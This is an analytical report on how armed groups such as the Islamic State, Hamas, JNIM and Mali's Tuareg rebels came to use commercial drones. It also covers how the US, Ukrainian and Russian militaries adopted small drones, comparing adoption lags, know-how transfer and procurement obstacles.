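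Accounts of the scale of drone attacks differ. Chávez and Swed cite a researcher at West Point who put the peak, in spring 2017, at 60 to 100 armed attacks a month. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues, relying on a press report from the battle, write of dozens of small bombings each day. A hundred attacks a month is about three a day, so the figures conflict unless the daily figure counts every bomb dropped. The monthly figure is safer for measuring adoption. An American general recalled 70 drones in the air within 24 hours, which he said nearly halted the Iraqi advance, but that total presumably included reconnaissance flights.

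Between 2018 and 2024, most groups that flew drones used them much as the Islamic State had. The main exception was the Houthi movement in Yemen, which struck targets hundreds of miles away with Iranian help. Seldon's *New Research Compares How Terrorist Groups and Cartels Are Using Drones* summarises a study that likewise found that groups with state sponsors had gone furthest. These groups flew military-grade drones, while terrorist groups without sponsors flew modified commercial ones, as Mexican cartels did.

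Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 showed how much a group could do with the older methods. A first wave of small commercial drones carrying explosives hit observation towers, cameras and communications along the Gaza border, while others dropped munitions on tanks and soldiers. The small drones were similar to those the Islamic State had flown over Mosul six years earlier. Hamas's main advance was in planning. It used the drones to blind the border force just as its fighters crossed.

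### How long adoption took

January 2013 is a reasonable date for when capable consumer drones became available. Earlier models existed, but most groups could not afford the price paid in Libya. The table shows how long each group took, counting from that month, to first use drones and to use them effectively.

| Group and use | First use | Lag | Effective use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hezbollah, flights over Israel | November 2004 | 8 years before | 2005, for publicity only | 8 years before |
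| Hamas, attack | Summer 2014 | 1.5 years | October 2023 at the latest | up to 10.8 years |
| Islamic State, filming and reconnaissance | 2013 or spring 2014 | 0 to 1.3 years | August 2014 | 1.6 years |
| Islamic State, attack | By October 2016 | up to 3.8 years | Early 2017 | about 4 years |

Hezbollah's lags are negative because it never depended on the consumer market. Its lag is better measured from when Iran became willing to supply it, but that date isn't public. The 1997 ambush is a rough substitute, since by then Hezbollah clearly understood what drones could do. It took Hezbollah seven more years to fly one over Israel, with Iran's help.

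Hamas's 1.5-year figure is similarly misleading because the drones it launched in 2014 were not consumer models. The 10.8-year figure is an upper limit, because outsiders could date Hamas's effective use only from its October 2023 attack. A group planning a surprise attack hides what it can do, so Hamas may have been ready years earlier.

Of the cases here, only the Islamic State's shows how fast a group can adopt a consumer product. Within about a year and a half, it was using drones effectively to film and scout, which is close to what DJI had built them to do. Using them effectively as weapons took about four years. DJI had made the aircraft stable and easy to fly, but nobody had designed it to carry explosives, so the Islamic State had to work that out through repeated failures. The extra two and a half years roughly reflect how much the group had to do for itself.

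Other groups may take much longer to adopt drones. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula had none until mid-2023, a lag of about ten and a half years. Dass attributes the decision to adopt them to the group's leader at the time, Khaled Batarfi, who wanted to improve its image while it was in decline. A forecaster could not have predicted that date from the characteristics of the drones alone.

### Who adopted and who did not

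For years, scholars studying how drones spread focused on military models, which armed groups seemed unlikely to get. Large military drones are expensive, states restrict their sale, and crews need bases and support to fly them. Chávez and Swed found three armed groups with military drones: Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all sponsored by Iran. The count rose to 40 groups, on every continent except Antarctica, when they included civilian drones.

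Civilian models removed the obstacles. A hobby drone costs a few hundred dollars, faces little or no regulation and needs almost no infrastructure. Armed groups can also use less capable drones than armies. An army that accepts legal limits on harming civilians needs accurate weapons and good sensors, which are expensive. A militia that only wants to see over the next ridge, or doesn't care whom it hits, can use a cheap drone. The older conclusion was probably right about military drones, but it was a poor guide to how soon armies would face drones flown by insurgents.

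The 40 groups recorded as using or trying to use drones equal only about 4 per cent of the 998 groups that *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (Chávez and Swed, 2024) analysed to find out which groups adopt them. The two counts come from separate datasets, so this share is approximate. The 40 also include groups such as Aum Shinrikyo that tried and failed, so the share of operational users is lower still.

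The 4 per cent also understates how attractive drones were to serious groups, because many of the 998 probably collapsed before 2013 or attacked only once or twice. Horowitz's study of suicide bombing had the same problem, and the adopters' share rose from 5 to 18 per cent when he excluded minor groups. If his filter kept the same proportion of groups here, about 280 would remain, and the 40 drone users would make up about 14 per cent of them, assuming it kept all 40. On that estimate, the two innovations reached broadly similar shares, but suicide bombing took about 25 years to do so. By 2019, good consumer drones had been available for only about six years, although some of the 40 groups had started using drones earlier.

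Chávez and Swed found that groups were more likely to adopt drones if they had Iranian sponsorship, a more intensive record of attacks or a role in drug trafficking, though Iranian sponsorship mattered less than ties to other groups. Adoption extended beyond the jihadists with Iranian sponsors and territory in the Middle East who were commonly associated with drones. That association is more accurate for attacks than for adoption. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, report that more than 90 per cent of drone strikes by non-state actors take place in the Middle East and North Africa.

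The link between intensive attacks and drone adoption may be weaker than it looks. Groups that carry out more attacks have more need of drones, but journalists also cover them more closely, so their drone use is more likely to be reported.

Rossiter (2018) gives a different reason why so few groups adopted drones. In *Drone usage by militant groups*, he argued that whether a group uses them depends heavily on its aims and the setting of its conflict, as well as on its capacity to adopt the technology. American commanders were then describing militant drones as a grave new threat, but he expected armies to adapt, as they had to earlier innovations. The Islamic State's surroundings support his point about setting. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues note that deserts and cities suit aerial surveillance, whereas dense forest blocks the view.

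Militants along the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan were rather slow to adopt drones, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, although the Pakistani Taliban now flies them. The United States hunted these militants with drones for more than a decade, so they knew as well as Hezbollah what drones could do, and by the mid-2010s cheap ones were on sale around the world. Being targeted by drones and having access to them were evidently not enough to make the militants adopt them quickly.

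Rossiter's argument affects what the 96 per cent implies about future adoption. If most non-adopters were willing but unable, adoption would keep rising as drones became easier to use and cheaper, but if they had little use for drones, such improvements would change less. After 2013, a lack of money or skill was less likely to keep a group from having a basic drone, so lack of need probably explains more of the remaining non-adoption than it once did. Nobody has tested this directly. To do so, researchers would need to record the terrain, targets and aims of non-adopters as carefully as those of adopters.

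### Gradual improvement or sudden bursts

The four-stage curve implies fairly steady progress, because companies keep improving their products. Dass, following other terrorism researchers, instead describes drone terrorism using punctuated equilibrium, the idea from evolutionary biology that species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. In this account, armed groups innovate in bursts, and other groups then copy them. Two decades of mostly failed experiments ended when the Islamic State weaponised commercial drones between 2014 and 2018. A plateau followed, and the war in Ukraine is expected to set off the next burst.

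The two accounts give the same date for the breakthrough but different causes. In the first, better products let many groups succeed at about the same time. The second gives more weight to one unusually capable group, whose example the others followed. Both are partly right about 2014 to 2018. Without cheap commercial drones, the Islamic State would have been stuck with home-built ones, but thousands of other buyers had the same drones and few built anything comparable.

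The plateau is the best evidence that the curve is not a complete explanation. Commercial drones kept getting better and cheaper after 2018, yet groups without a state sponsor went on using them in much the same way. The curve's competition stage, in which countermeasures hold groups back, is a plausible explanation for Iraq and Israel. It is less plausible for Africa, where Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, was still urging armies to acquire countermeasures as armed groups moved from surveillance to attack. UNIDIR also attributed little to defences. It found that, in incidents up to June 2023, African groups flew drones in an ad hoc, opportunistic way and none had a well-resourced programme.

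UNIDIR also found that drone use in Africa became more frequent and spread to new areas throughout those years. So during the plateau, the number of groups flying drones kept rising while the capabilities of the most advanced unsponsored groups changed little. The gradual account describes the rising number of groups well, but the burst account better describes the capabilities of the most advanced ones.

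The accounts also lead to different forecasts. An analyst in 2012 who extrapolated from eighteen years of failed plots would have expected very little from groups without a state sponsor. One who watched the consumer market would have noticed the Phantom in January 2013, about four years before the Islamic State was bombing Mosul from the air. In 2018, however, an analyst watching the market would have predicted steadily more sophisticated attacks, and would have been wrong about most groups without a state sponsor for about six years. One who expected a plateau would have done better, but could easily have missed the danger of 7 October, when Hamas combined familiar drones with a much better plan.

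A theory of bursts is also weak on timing. If they arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of at least one in the next five years is

P = 1 − e^(−5r)

One burst in thirty years gives r = 1/30 and a chance of 15 per cent. If Ukraine has already set off another, the count is two and the chance rises to 28 per cent. Because a single event nearly doubles the forecast, forecasters can't tell from the history of drones alone when the next burst will come. Those who accept this account need some other sign, such as a war in which armies are trying out cheap commercial equipment in large numbers, or a group that has territory, engineers and a formal drone unit.

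An armed group's adoption of drones may also look sudden to outsiders because the slow work behind it went unreported. In late 2024 the Syrian group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham flew explosive first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, in the offensive that overthrew Bashar al-Assad. Dass writes that the group's drone unit had by then spent more than ten years on research, development and training operators.

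## How know-how passes between groups and from states

Know-how transfer is the passing of practical skill by trainers, allies, sponsors or manuals, as distinct from access to equipment. Most armed groups can now buy much the same small drones, but they differ a great deal in whom they can learn from. Small drones were on sale for almost all of the decade that Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's drone unit spent on development and training, so a lack of equipment did not hold it back. Al-Qaeda likewise had money and weapons for years before it sent commanders to learn suicide bombing from Hezbollah.

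Mali is the best-documented recent case. Its military government, backed by Russian paramilitaries since 2021, has been fighting two rebel groups. One is a Tuareg-led separatist movement in the north, now called the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA). The other is JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*, a Reuters investigation by Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), cites experts who say the groups buy commercial drones, smuggle them into the desert and refit them. Reuters could not find out where the groups bought them, but the drones cost only a few hundred dollars each, and similar ones had been on sale for a decade before either group is known to have attacked with one.

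Equipment becomes more of a constraint once a group starts using drones heavily. In Le Point's *Conflits au Sahel* (2026), counterterrorism adviser Niccola Milnes described a serious inventory problem among the Sahel's armed groups. The groups have no flight simulators, and heat, sand and failing batteries destroy aircraft, so every drone lost in practice is hard to replace. A shortage of spare drones therefore also slows training.

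### The record in Mali

The FLA's spokesman, Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, told Reuters that Ukrainians had trained its fighters on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023. The group's drone team, "Unit 6", launched its first one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, in July 2024, against Russian and Malian troops at Tinzaouaten on the Algerian border. Ramadane said this was about ten months after the training, so the course took up about a tenth of the time between its start and the first attack. Reuters does not describe what the fighters did in between, but they had to form the unit, obtain and refit drones, and practise. Milnes similarly thought that JNIM must have prepared for at least a year to reach the skill with FPV drones it showed in April 2026.

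JNIM began using drones at about the time of the FLA's course, but with less success. In September 2023 one of its quadcopters dropped two bombs on a rival militia in central Mali, and neither exploded. Data that ACLED gave Reuters show 187 drone attacks by JNIM from then to mid-November 2026, and 48 by the separatist FLA and its predecessors.

JNIM first used armed drones ten years and eight months after good consumer drones went on sale in January 2013. That figure overstates the group's delay, because JNIM formed only in 2017, about six and a half years before that first use.

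March 2025 is a reasonable date for the start of JNIM's regular drone use, eight years after the group formed and eighteen months after the failed first drop. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026) cites a count by the Policy Center for the New South, a Moroccan research institute, of more than 30 drone attacks in the Sahel between September 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 82 per cent took place between March and June 2025, which is about 25 attacks in four months, after roughly five in the previous eighteen months. The count covers the whole region, but JNIM was the most active group.

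Attacks then became much more frequent, though the available counts can't show by how much. In October 2025, *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) counted at least 17 by JNIM, and ACLED's figure thirteen months later was eleven times as high. Some of that difference must come from how each source counts, since the Moroccan institute had already found more than 30 attacks in the region by June 2025. An ambush near Niono, in central Mali, on 28 September 2026 is better evidence that drones have become part of JNIM's normal tactics. Drones struck a convoy of Malian and Russian troops before JNIM's fighters attacked on the ground, according to *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (Noude, 2026).

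### State sponsors and foreign trainers

Iran is the usual example of a state sponsor, and its help to Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis included both military aircraft and training. Ukraine's reported role in Mali has relied much more on sharing skills. Its motive is fairly clear from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which quotes Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukraine's military intelligence, promising in 2023 to "keep killing Russians anywhere on the face of this world" until victory, and describes support for groups fighting Russia's African partners as one way of doing so.

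On 2 November 2026 Ukraine's foreign ministry dismissed claims from Mali and Niger that Ukraine was helping illegal armed groups and meddling in the region. Ukraine's military and intelligence services did not answer Reuters's questions, and Reuters could not determine who from Ukraine had helped the FLA. The FLA acknowledges the training but says Ukrainians took no direct part in its operations.

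Some Ukrainians have given a different account. *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (Kottasová, 2026), a CNN report, describes a team of Ukrainian drone operators working in the Malian desert. According to the analyst Sergey Eledinov's summary of the report in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026), about fifteen specialists train FLA fighters and help run operations, and one operator said Ukrainians had helped the rebels take the northern town of Kidal in 2026. A spokesman for Ukrainian military intelligence had hinted at such help in 2024, when he said that the rebels who fought at Tinzaouaten had all the necessary information. Mali and Niger then broke off relations with Kyiv, which denied involvement.

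Some form of training is fairly well established, because the rebels and the Ukrainian operators have each described it, although one account is of a course abroad in 2023 and the other is of work inside Mali in 2026. The claim that the operators helped in battle is weaker, because it comes from operators who have some reason to exaggerate their part. The FLA has an equally obvious reason to understate it.

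According to *Mali : CNN révèle la présence de spécialistes ukrainiens auprès des rebelles touaregs* (Amoussou, 2026), one instructor told CNN that he receives the drone's video over the internet and tells the pilot by radio where to fly. Unlike a course, which teaches trainees a skill they keep, remote guidance gives them an expert's judgement only while the connection works and the expert is willing to help. A group can therefore use drones well before its own pilots are good, so an observer who dates effective use from the attacks may overestimate what the group could do alone.

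Eledinov doubts that fifteen people, however well supplied, can raise the fighters' general standard or change the character of the war, and he notes that the FLA took Kidal together with JNIM. He is probably right about the war as a whole, but a small team matters more to a drone unit, which may have only a few dozen pilots. The training may also reach beyond the FLA, since Amoussou reports that trainees from Chad, Niger and Burkina Faso had come to Mali for similar lessons.

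The Islamic State has sent trainers to its own branches. According to a July 2025 United Nations report cited by Dass, 13 of them travelled from the Middle East to the area around Lake Chad towards the end of 2024 to help with getting, assembling and using drones. The local branch, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), carried out its first armed drone attack in December 2024, with four aircraft. The trainers seem to have helped a group that was already close to using armed drones. ISWAP had used drones for scouting since 2020 and had probably been experimenting with armed ones since 2022 or 2023. The interval between the trainers' arrival and the first attack was also much shorter than the FLA's ten months. ISWAP did not become a heavy user even with their help, since ACLED records only 15 ISWAP drone attacks from 2024 to November 2026.

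### Allies, veterans and footage

Skills also move between groups that know each other. Dass reports that an FLA colonel linked to its drone operations joined JNIM in mid-2024, and that JNIM's drone activity has increased since. He infers that the colonel probably improved JNIM's capabilities. Reuters could not determine whether JNIM had benefited from the FLA's Ukrainian training. JNIM dropped its first bombs at about the time the FLA was being trained, some nine months before the colonel joined, so its first attempt must have had another source. He may still have contributed to the regular use that began in 2025.

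Experts cited by Solano say technical knowledge also spreads around the region through family and ethnic ties across porous borders. The Houthis passed Iranian drone expertise to al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch despite their religious differences. The Somali group al-Shabaab sent several hundred fighters to that branch for training. Iran's instruction can therefore reach groups it does not sponsor.

Veterans of other wars are the least documented route. A researcher at the Institute for Security Studies suggested to Dass that foreign fighters may have brought drone skills to African groups, but Dass names no group shown to have gained them this way. The case of the Mexican cartels is more concrete. In GNET's *From Kyiv to Culiacán* (2026), Matilde Gamba writes that cartel members are adapting tactics from Ukraine through online material and may also be seeking combat experience there. Any who did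 fight in Ukraine would still have to teach others at home.

The cartels' interest in drones predates the war in Ukraine. They were modifying commercial quadcopters for smuggling by the early 2010s, then used drones for surveillance, and now routinely attack rivals and police with them. Because they already had pilots, money and enemies, they could learn new uses for drones from footage of the war. A group without pilots would gain much less from the same videos.

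Online material is still the only one of these routes that needs no personal contact. In a policy brief for the Egmont Institute (2026), Delina Goxho attributes JNIM's use of FPV drones in Burkina Faso in February 2025 to lessons from watching state forces and the war in Ukraine. Dass adds that satellite internet such as Starlink has made such information easier to get in remote areas. Groups probably learn the idea and the method by watching and gain the skill through practice. JNIM's failed drop is consistent with this, but a single failure is weak evidence because trained groups fail too.

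### Whether groups without trainers are slower

Dass finds that most groups first use drones for scouting or filming and only later for attacks. His dates for the two steps allow a rough comparison of how long groups take to turn a familiar tool into a weapon.

| Group | First reported use, unarmed | First armed attack | Gap | Outside help reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State in the Sahel | August 2022 | May 2025 | 2 years 9 months | Possibly Islamic State trainers |
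| ISWAP | 2020 | December 2024 | 4 to 5 years | 13 Islamic State trainers |
| Al-Shabaab | January 2020 | None by October 2025 | Over 5 years 9 months | Al-Qaeda in Yemen, the Houthis |
| Islamic State in Mozambique | May 2020 | None by October 2025 | Over 5 years 5 months | None |

The group with no reported help had still not attacked with drones, which is consistent with outside help speeding adoption. But neither had al-Shabaab, which had the longest list of foreign contacts and had recruited engineers. Difficulty getting drones may be part of the reason, since in September 2024 the security forces of Puntland, a region of Somalia, intercepted armed drones that were probably on their way to al-Shabaab from the Houthis. In Mali, JNIM attacked ten months before the FLA and has carried out almost four times as many attacks, although only the FLA is known to have had state training. But JNIM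 also operates in more countries and so has more occasions to attack, which means the comparison doesn't settle whether outside help speeds adoption.

This evidence does not establish that groups without a sponsor or trainer take longer to reach first armed use. The cases are few, and some groups counted as unaided may have had undisclosed help. Trainers also choose whom to teach, and the groups they choose might have adopted sooner than others anyway. Ukraine had reason to help the FLA because the FLA was already fighting Russians, and the Islamic State had reason to send its experts to a branch that was already experimenting.

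There is better evidence that outside help affects whether a group adopts drones and which types it gets than that it affects how quickly the group adopts them. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* found that whether a group acquires drones, and which type, seems to depend on external support, the territory the group controls and its members' technical skill. Chávez and Swed found that ties to other groups best predict adoption. Neither study measures how long adoption takes. Testing whether help speeds adoption would require comparing the hazard rate of a group's first drone attack before and after help begins, and comparing both with the rate for groups that never got help.

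### Did the FPV drone spread faster?

How quickly the FPV drone spread depends on the starting date. Goxho notes that the Islamic State was already using consumer FPV technology for reconnaissance at the height of its power. Counting from when the equipment went on sale, the FPV drone took at least seven years to reach Mali as a weapon, which is not obviously quick. The new development in 2023 was its large-scale use in Ukraine.

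Lags can instead be counted from a method's first prominent military use, which shows how long others took to copy it. According to the Ukrainian journalist Sashko Chubko (allAfrica, 2026), Ukraine used modified quadcopters on a mass scale around 2022 and had introduced FPV drones by 2023. Because he gives only years, each lag measured from Ukraine's use is a range.

| Method | Counted from | Copied by | First attack | Lag |
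|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs dropped from quadcopters | Islamic State over Mosul, January 2017 | JNIM | September 2023 | 6 years 8 months |
| Bombs dropped from quadcopters | Mass use in Ukraine, 2022 | JNIM | September 2023 | 9 to 20 months |
| FPV drones | Introduction in Ukraine, 2023 | FLA | July 2024 | 7 to 18 months |
| FPV drones | Introduction in Ukraine, 2023 | JNIM | February 2025 | 14 to 25 months |

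The FLA's row assumes that its first one-way drones were FPV models, which Ramadane would not confirm.

FPV drones spread to JNIM three to six times as fast as quadcopter bombs if we time the quadcopter bombs from their use over Mosul, but about equally fast if we time them from their use in Ukraine. Measured from Ukraine, both methods reached the Sahel within about two years. So did fibre-optic drones, which pilots control through a cable that can't be jammed. Russia used them on a mass scale in 2024, and Dass reported that the FLA had them by October 2025. These dates support Goxho's view that knowledge travels faster and further from Ukraine than it did from Mosul more than they support the idea that FPV drones spread unusually easily.

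Growing need is a competing explanation. The Sentry's *Who Is Responsible for Mali's Air War?* (2026) reports that Mali's forces received Turkish TB2 combat drones in December 2022, nine months before JNIM's first attempt. An analyst at the International Crisis Group told Dass that the damage from such drones may have pushed the rebels to adopt their own. The rebels' sudden interest after 2022 could therefore reflect the war in Ukraine, the threat from the army's new drones or both. Trainers alone can't explain that interest, because JNIM moved at least as early as the FLA.

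Mali's government also has a foreign backer, Russia. Lewis (2026), in *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, reports that Russian troops in Mali introduced a new type of one-way attack drone in 2026, and that air and drone strikes more than doubled after the rebels' April offensive. Those troops belong to Russia's defence ministry, so their use of the drone doesn't show that Mali's own army has learned to use it.

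## How state militaries adopted small drones

An army can order a small drone as easily as a militia can, but in peacetime it has to take several steps before soldiers may fly one. Staff officers write a requirement stating what the army needs and why. Officials find money in the budget, testers check that the product works, and security specialists check that it doesn't send data to a foreign government. The army then signs a contract, trains operators, and writes doctrine, its guidance on how units should fight with the equipment. Armed groups skip most of these steps or do them informally.

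The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Pentagon's costliest weapons programs take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. In June 2026 GAO contrasted that with commercial technology cycles "measured in months".

Twelve years is a poor benchmark for small drones, because most of those programmes involve aircraft, ships and missiles that companies still have to develop. The Pentagon also has a faster route, meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that joined it between 2018 and 2025 started with immature technology, which delayed them. DJI had already developed small drones and was selling them in shops, so any delay in adopting them had to come from steps other than development.

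Budgeting is one of the steps that slow the Pentagon's adoption of small drones. Staff start preparing a year's budget about two years before anyone can spend it. According to Legis1's summary of GAO's findings, officials also have to secure long-term funding before commanders fully understand what they need, and then have a reason to spend it quickly in case it goes to another programme. The delay is tolerable for a warship that will serve for decades, but a drone budgeted two years ahead will probably be out of date when the money arrives.

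### States led in large drones

States were far ahead of armed groups in large military drones. The United States flew jet-powered reconnaissance drones over China and Vietnam from 1964, forty years before Hezbollah's first publicised flight over Israel. The lead was about five years for armed drones. An American Predator first fired missiles in combat in Afghanistan in 2001, and Hezbollah launched three armed drones in 2006. Iran supplied Hezbollah's drones, so even that gap mainly reflects when a state was willing to share the technology.

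Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017), in *Droning On*, used the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones among states and found that both interest and capacity affected which states got them. Countries with territorial disputes or a terrorism problem were more likely to seek drones. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely than mixed regimes to develop armed drones. Technological capacity mattered most for the most sophisticated models, strongly predicting whether a state obtained them.

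Armed groups often adopted small commercial drones before state militaries did. The Islamic State was bombing Iraqi troops from quadcopters in early 2017, when few armies had anything similar. Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed argue in a 2023 article, *Emulating underdogs*, that the Russian and Ukrainian armies copied a way of fighting that armed groups had developed. Scholars of military innovation more often expect weaker forces to copy stronger ones.

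Their argument is more convincing for attacks than for scouting. In 2014 Ukrainian volunteers formed a group called Aerorozvidka, which flew commercial and home-built drones for the army in the Donbas, around the time the Islamic State began filming from the air. Whether the Ukrainian state or the Islamic State was first to scout with small drones depends on whether volunteers count as part of the army.

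### How the United States banned, approved and then rushed to buy

The US Army was using commercial drones by August 2017, when an Army memo ordered units to stop using DJI products because of cyber vulnerabilities. The memo described DJI's drones as the off-the-shelf models the Army used most widely and mentioned more than 300 approvals to fly them. The Army therefore first used commercial drones at most four years and seven months after DJI's Phantom went on sale, well before most of the armed groups that ever adopted drones.

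The Army then lost much of that experience. In May 2018 the Pentagon suspended purchases of all commercial drones until it could assess the security risk. In December 2019 Congress barred the military from buying Chinese-made drones or drones with certain Chinese parts, such as cameras, radios and flight controllers. The worry was reasonable, since a drone's video and location could reveal where troops were, but the Islamic State accepted that risk and used the same products.

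In August 2020 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from commercial firms, announced five approved drones, the start of an approved-supplier list called Blue UAS. Units could buy small drones again, but from a short list and usually at much higher prices than DJI's.

The next attempt was Replicator, which Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, with a possible war against China in mind. By August 2025, when the 24 months ended, the military had received hundreds, according to press reports. Replicator had support from the top of the Pentagon and a public deadline, so its shortfall is evidence that senior attention alone doesn't make adoption fast.

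Soldiers meanwhile experimented on their own. Defense One's *Across the Army, units lean into drone experimentation* (2024) describes a growing number of units in which junior officers and enlisted soldiers were working out how to train with drones and use them. Such units resemble an armed group in its early stages, with a few enthusiasts and little support. An essay in Small Wars Journal explains why this approach is hard to sustain. Each commercial model that a unit buys needs its own spare parts, which the Army's supply system doesn't stock, and without a formal programme nobody can require the manufacturer to keep them available. The formal procedures that delay first use also secure the supplies an army needs for routine use.

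In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth withdrew many of the restrictions. According to StrategyPage's *American Military Adopts Drones* (2025), the main change was to treat small drones as munitions. They had previously counted as equipment, which came with accessories, storage requirements and special training. Brigade and division commanders could now order drones themselves and decide who got them. The Pentagon also set a deadline of 30 September 2026, the end of the fiscal year, for equipping every squad with small drones.

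### What was still slow after the rules changed

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, launched in 2025, allows a rough test of how much the old rules had mattered. It buys cheap one-way attack drones through competitions called Gauntlets, in which soldiers fly the drones and the companies whose drones perform best win orders. The table shows the program's timings alongside those of earlier US efforts.

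| Step | Time for small drones in the United States |
|---|---|
| Deciding to buy FPV attack drones in quantity | 19 to 30 months from Ukraine's introduction of them in 2023 to the July 2025 directive |
| Budget | About 2 years ahead in the normal cycle |
| Testing | Weeks for each competition, with about 6 months between competitions |
| Security approval | 27 months from the 2018 suspension to the first approved drones |
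| Contract and delivery | 4.5 months planned, about 9 at the pace reached by August 2026 |
| Training | Unfinished 14 months after the directive |
| Doctrine | Still changing in September 2026 |

The delivery figure comes from the first Gauntlet, which ended in March 2026. The Pentagon wanted half of the drones within two and a half months (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*), but it accepted its first batch only in June (Edwards 2026, *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*). By 25 August the eleven companies had delivered 13,440 of the 22,320 drones on order, and only three companies had finished. If deliveries continue at the same average rate, the order will take about twice as long as planned.

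Roblin thinks the likely explanation is a shortage of parts the US military can legally use, since money and effort were plentiful. Ukraine and Russia build many millions of FPV drones a year from cheap Chinese motors, batteries and electronics, which US law bans from American military drones. The 2025 reforms left that law in place. Even at a cautious estimate of three million drones a year, the entire first US order would equal less than three days of their combined production.

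The Pentagon accepted this part of the delay deliberately. It knew about the shortage when it designed the competition and hoped that large orders would persuade American companies to start making the parts. An army that expects to fight China has good reason not to depend on Chinese motors. Militias do not have this concern, and neither did Ukraine in 2022, because China was not its enemy and Ukraine needed drones immediately.

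Testing was quick and probably worth the time. In the Pentagon's first Gauntlet trial, only 24 per cent of the drones flew 10 kilometres. In the second, all 11 models that soldiers tested at long distance reached 15 (Harper 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*). An army that ordered in bulk without a trial could have bought thousands of drones that fell short. The Pentagon has cut back on testing elsewhere, and a watchdog found that staff cuts let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness and survivability (Scanlon 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

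Training is now the main constraint. Colonel Gregory Merkl, who directs the Army's part of the programme, said in September 2026 that the Army had enough attack drones for every squad but not enough soldiers able to fly them, according to Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators*. Units had accepted 12,080 drones by then, though each one is destroyed in its first successful attack. A month earlier, the Army was training a class of only about 30 specialist drone soldiers, according to Nieberg (2026), in *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school*.

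South Korea has put training first. Defence Blog's *South Korea to train every soldier as drone operator* describes a budget of 20.5 billion won, of which 19 billion would buy more than 11,000 training drones, at least one for every squad, at about 1.7 million won (a little over $1,000) each. The army would also pay for a corps of instructors and turn unused buildings on its bases into practice areas. The training will not make soldiers better armed at first, but they will be able to use attack drones when the army buys them.

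The US Army has also been changing its mind about who should fly drones. *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (Seck, 2025) reports that the division concluded its units could handle only a limited number of drones. The Army meanwhile created a 600-member experimental drone battalion in Europe to learn from Ukraine, then decided to close it after less than a year. *As experimental drone battalion ends, Army aims to push drones* (Sampson, 2026) reports that Army leaders said the unit had always been temporary and that drones belonged in every part of the force, down to the squad. Both positions are defensible, because squads that own drones can react at once, but a nine-soldier squad that assigns one soldier to flying has fewer to do everything else.

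Some headline figures make American adoption look further along than it is. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026) covers deliveries to US forces in the Middle East, but more than 24,000 of those systems were defences against drones and about 1,300 were one-way attack drones.

The Pentagon's goal for the Drone Dominance Program is more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Harper reports that the Pentagon ordered about 30,000 after the first Gauntlet, more than the 22,320 on the tracker, and plans to order about 60,000 after the second. It would then need to order at least 110,000 more in the later rounds to reach its goal. The last round should take place around the autumn of 2027, so the Pentagon may order enough drones by the end of that year, but it probably won't have received them all.

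A lack of money is unlikely to be the obstacle to US adoption of small drones. *The Dawn of the Drone Wars* (Seck, 2026) reports a US request of $53.6 billion for drones and $20.6 billion for defences against them in fiscal year 2027. DefenseScoop reports that the Army and Marine Corps together plan to buy at least a million drones over several years.

### Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine went through similar steps in a different order. Volunteers, charities and front-line units bought commercial drones first, and the requirement, budget and doctrine came later. In July 2022, five months after Russia's full-scale invasion, the government launched a fundraising and purchasing campaign called the Army of Drones. Ukraine still uses consumer models, and allAfrica's *Is Africa Becoming a New Arena for Adaptive Drone Warfare?* (2026) lists Chinese-made Mavics that retail for under $5,000.

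Ukraine went from crowdfunded quadcopters to industrial production in about two years. In 2023 the government simplified the process for admitting a new drone into service and allowed companies a profit of up to 25 per cent on state contracts, which gave small workshops a reason to expand. President Volodymyr Zelensky set a target of a million drones for 2024, and the government reported passing it. That year Ukraine also made its drone forces a separate branch of the military.

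Companies and pilots kept changing the drones after they entered service. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the U.S. Army Backing Off on Drones?*, Horowitz credits Ukraine with repair networks, six-week software update cycles and command arrangements built around cheap drones. He thinks Ukraine is adopting them faster than its much larger enemy can. The Pentagon holds its drone competitions about six months apart, which is enough time for Ukraine to complete four software cycles.

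Russia's troops also relied on volunteers for quadcopters early in the war, despite the country's bigger industrial base and more centralised procurement system. Russia still reached a similar scale, and President Vladimir Putin said its forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Both governments' totals are hard to check and combine several types of drone. However, drones caused 70 per cent of battlefield deaths and injuries in Ukraine in 2024, according to Allen, which is other evidence that the scale was real.

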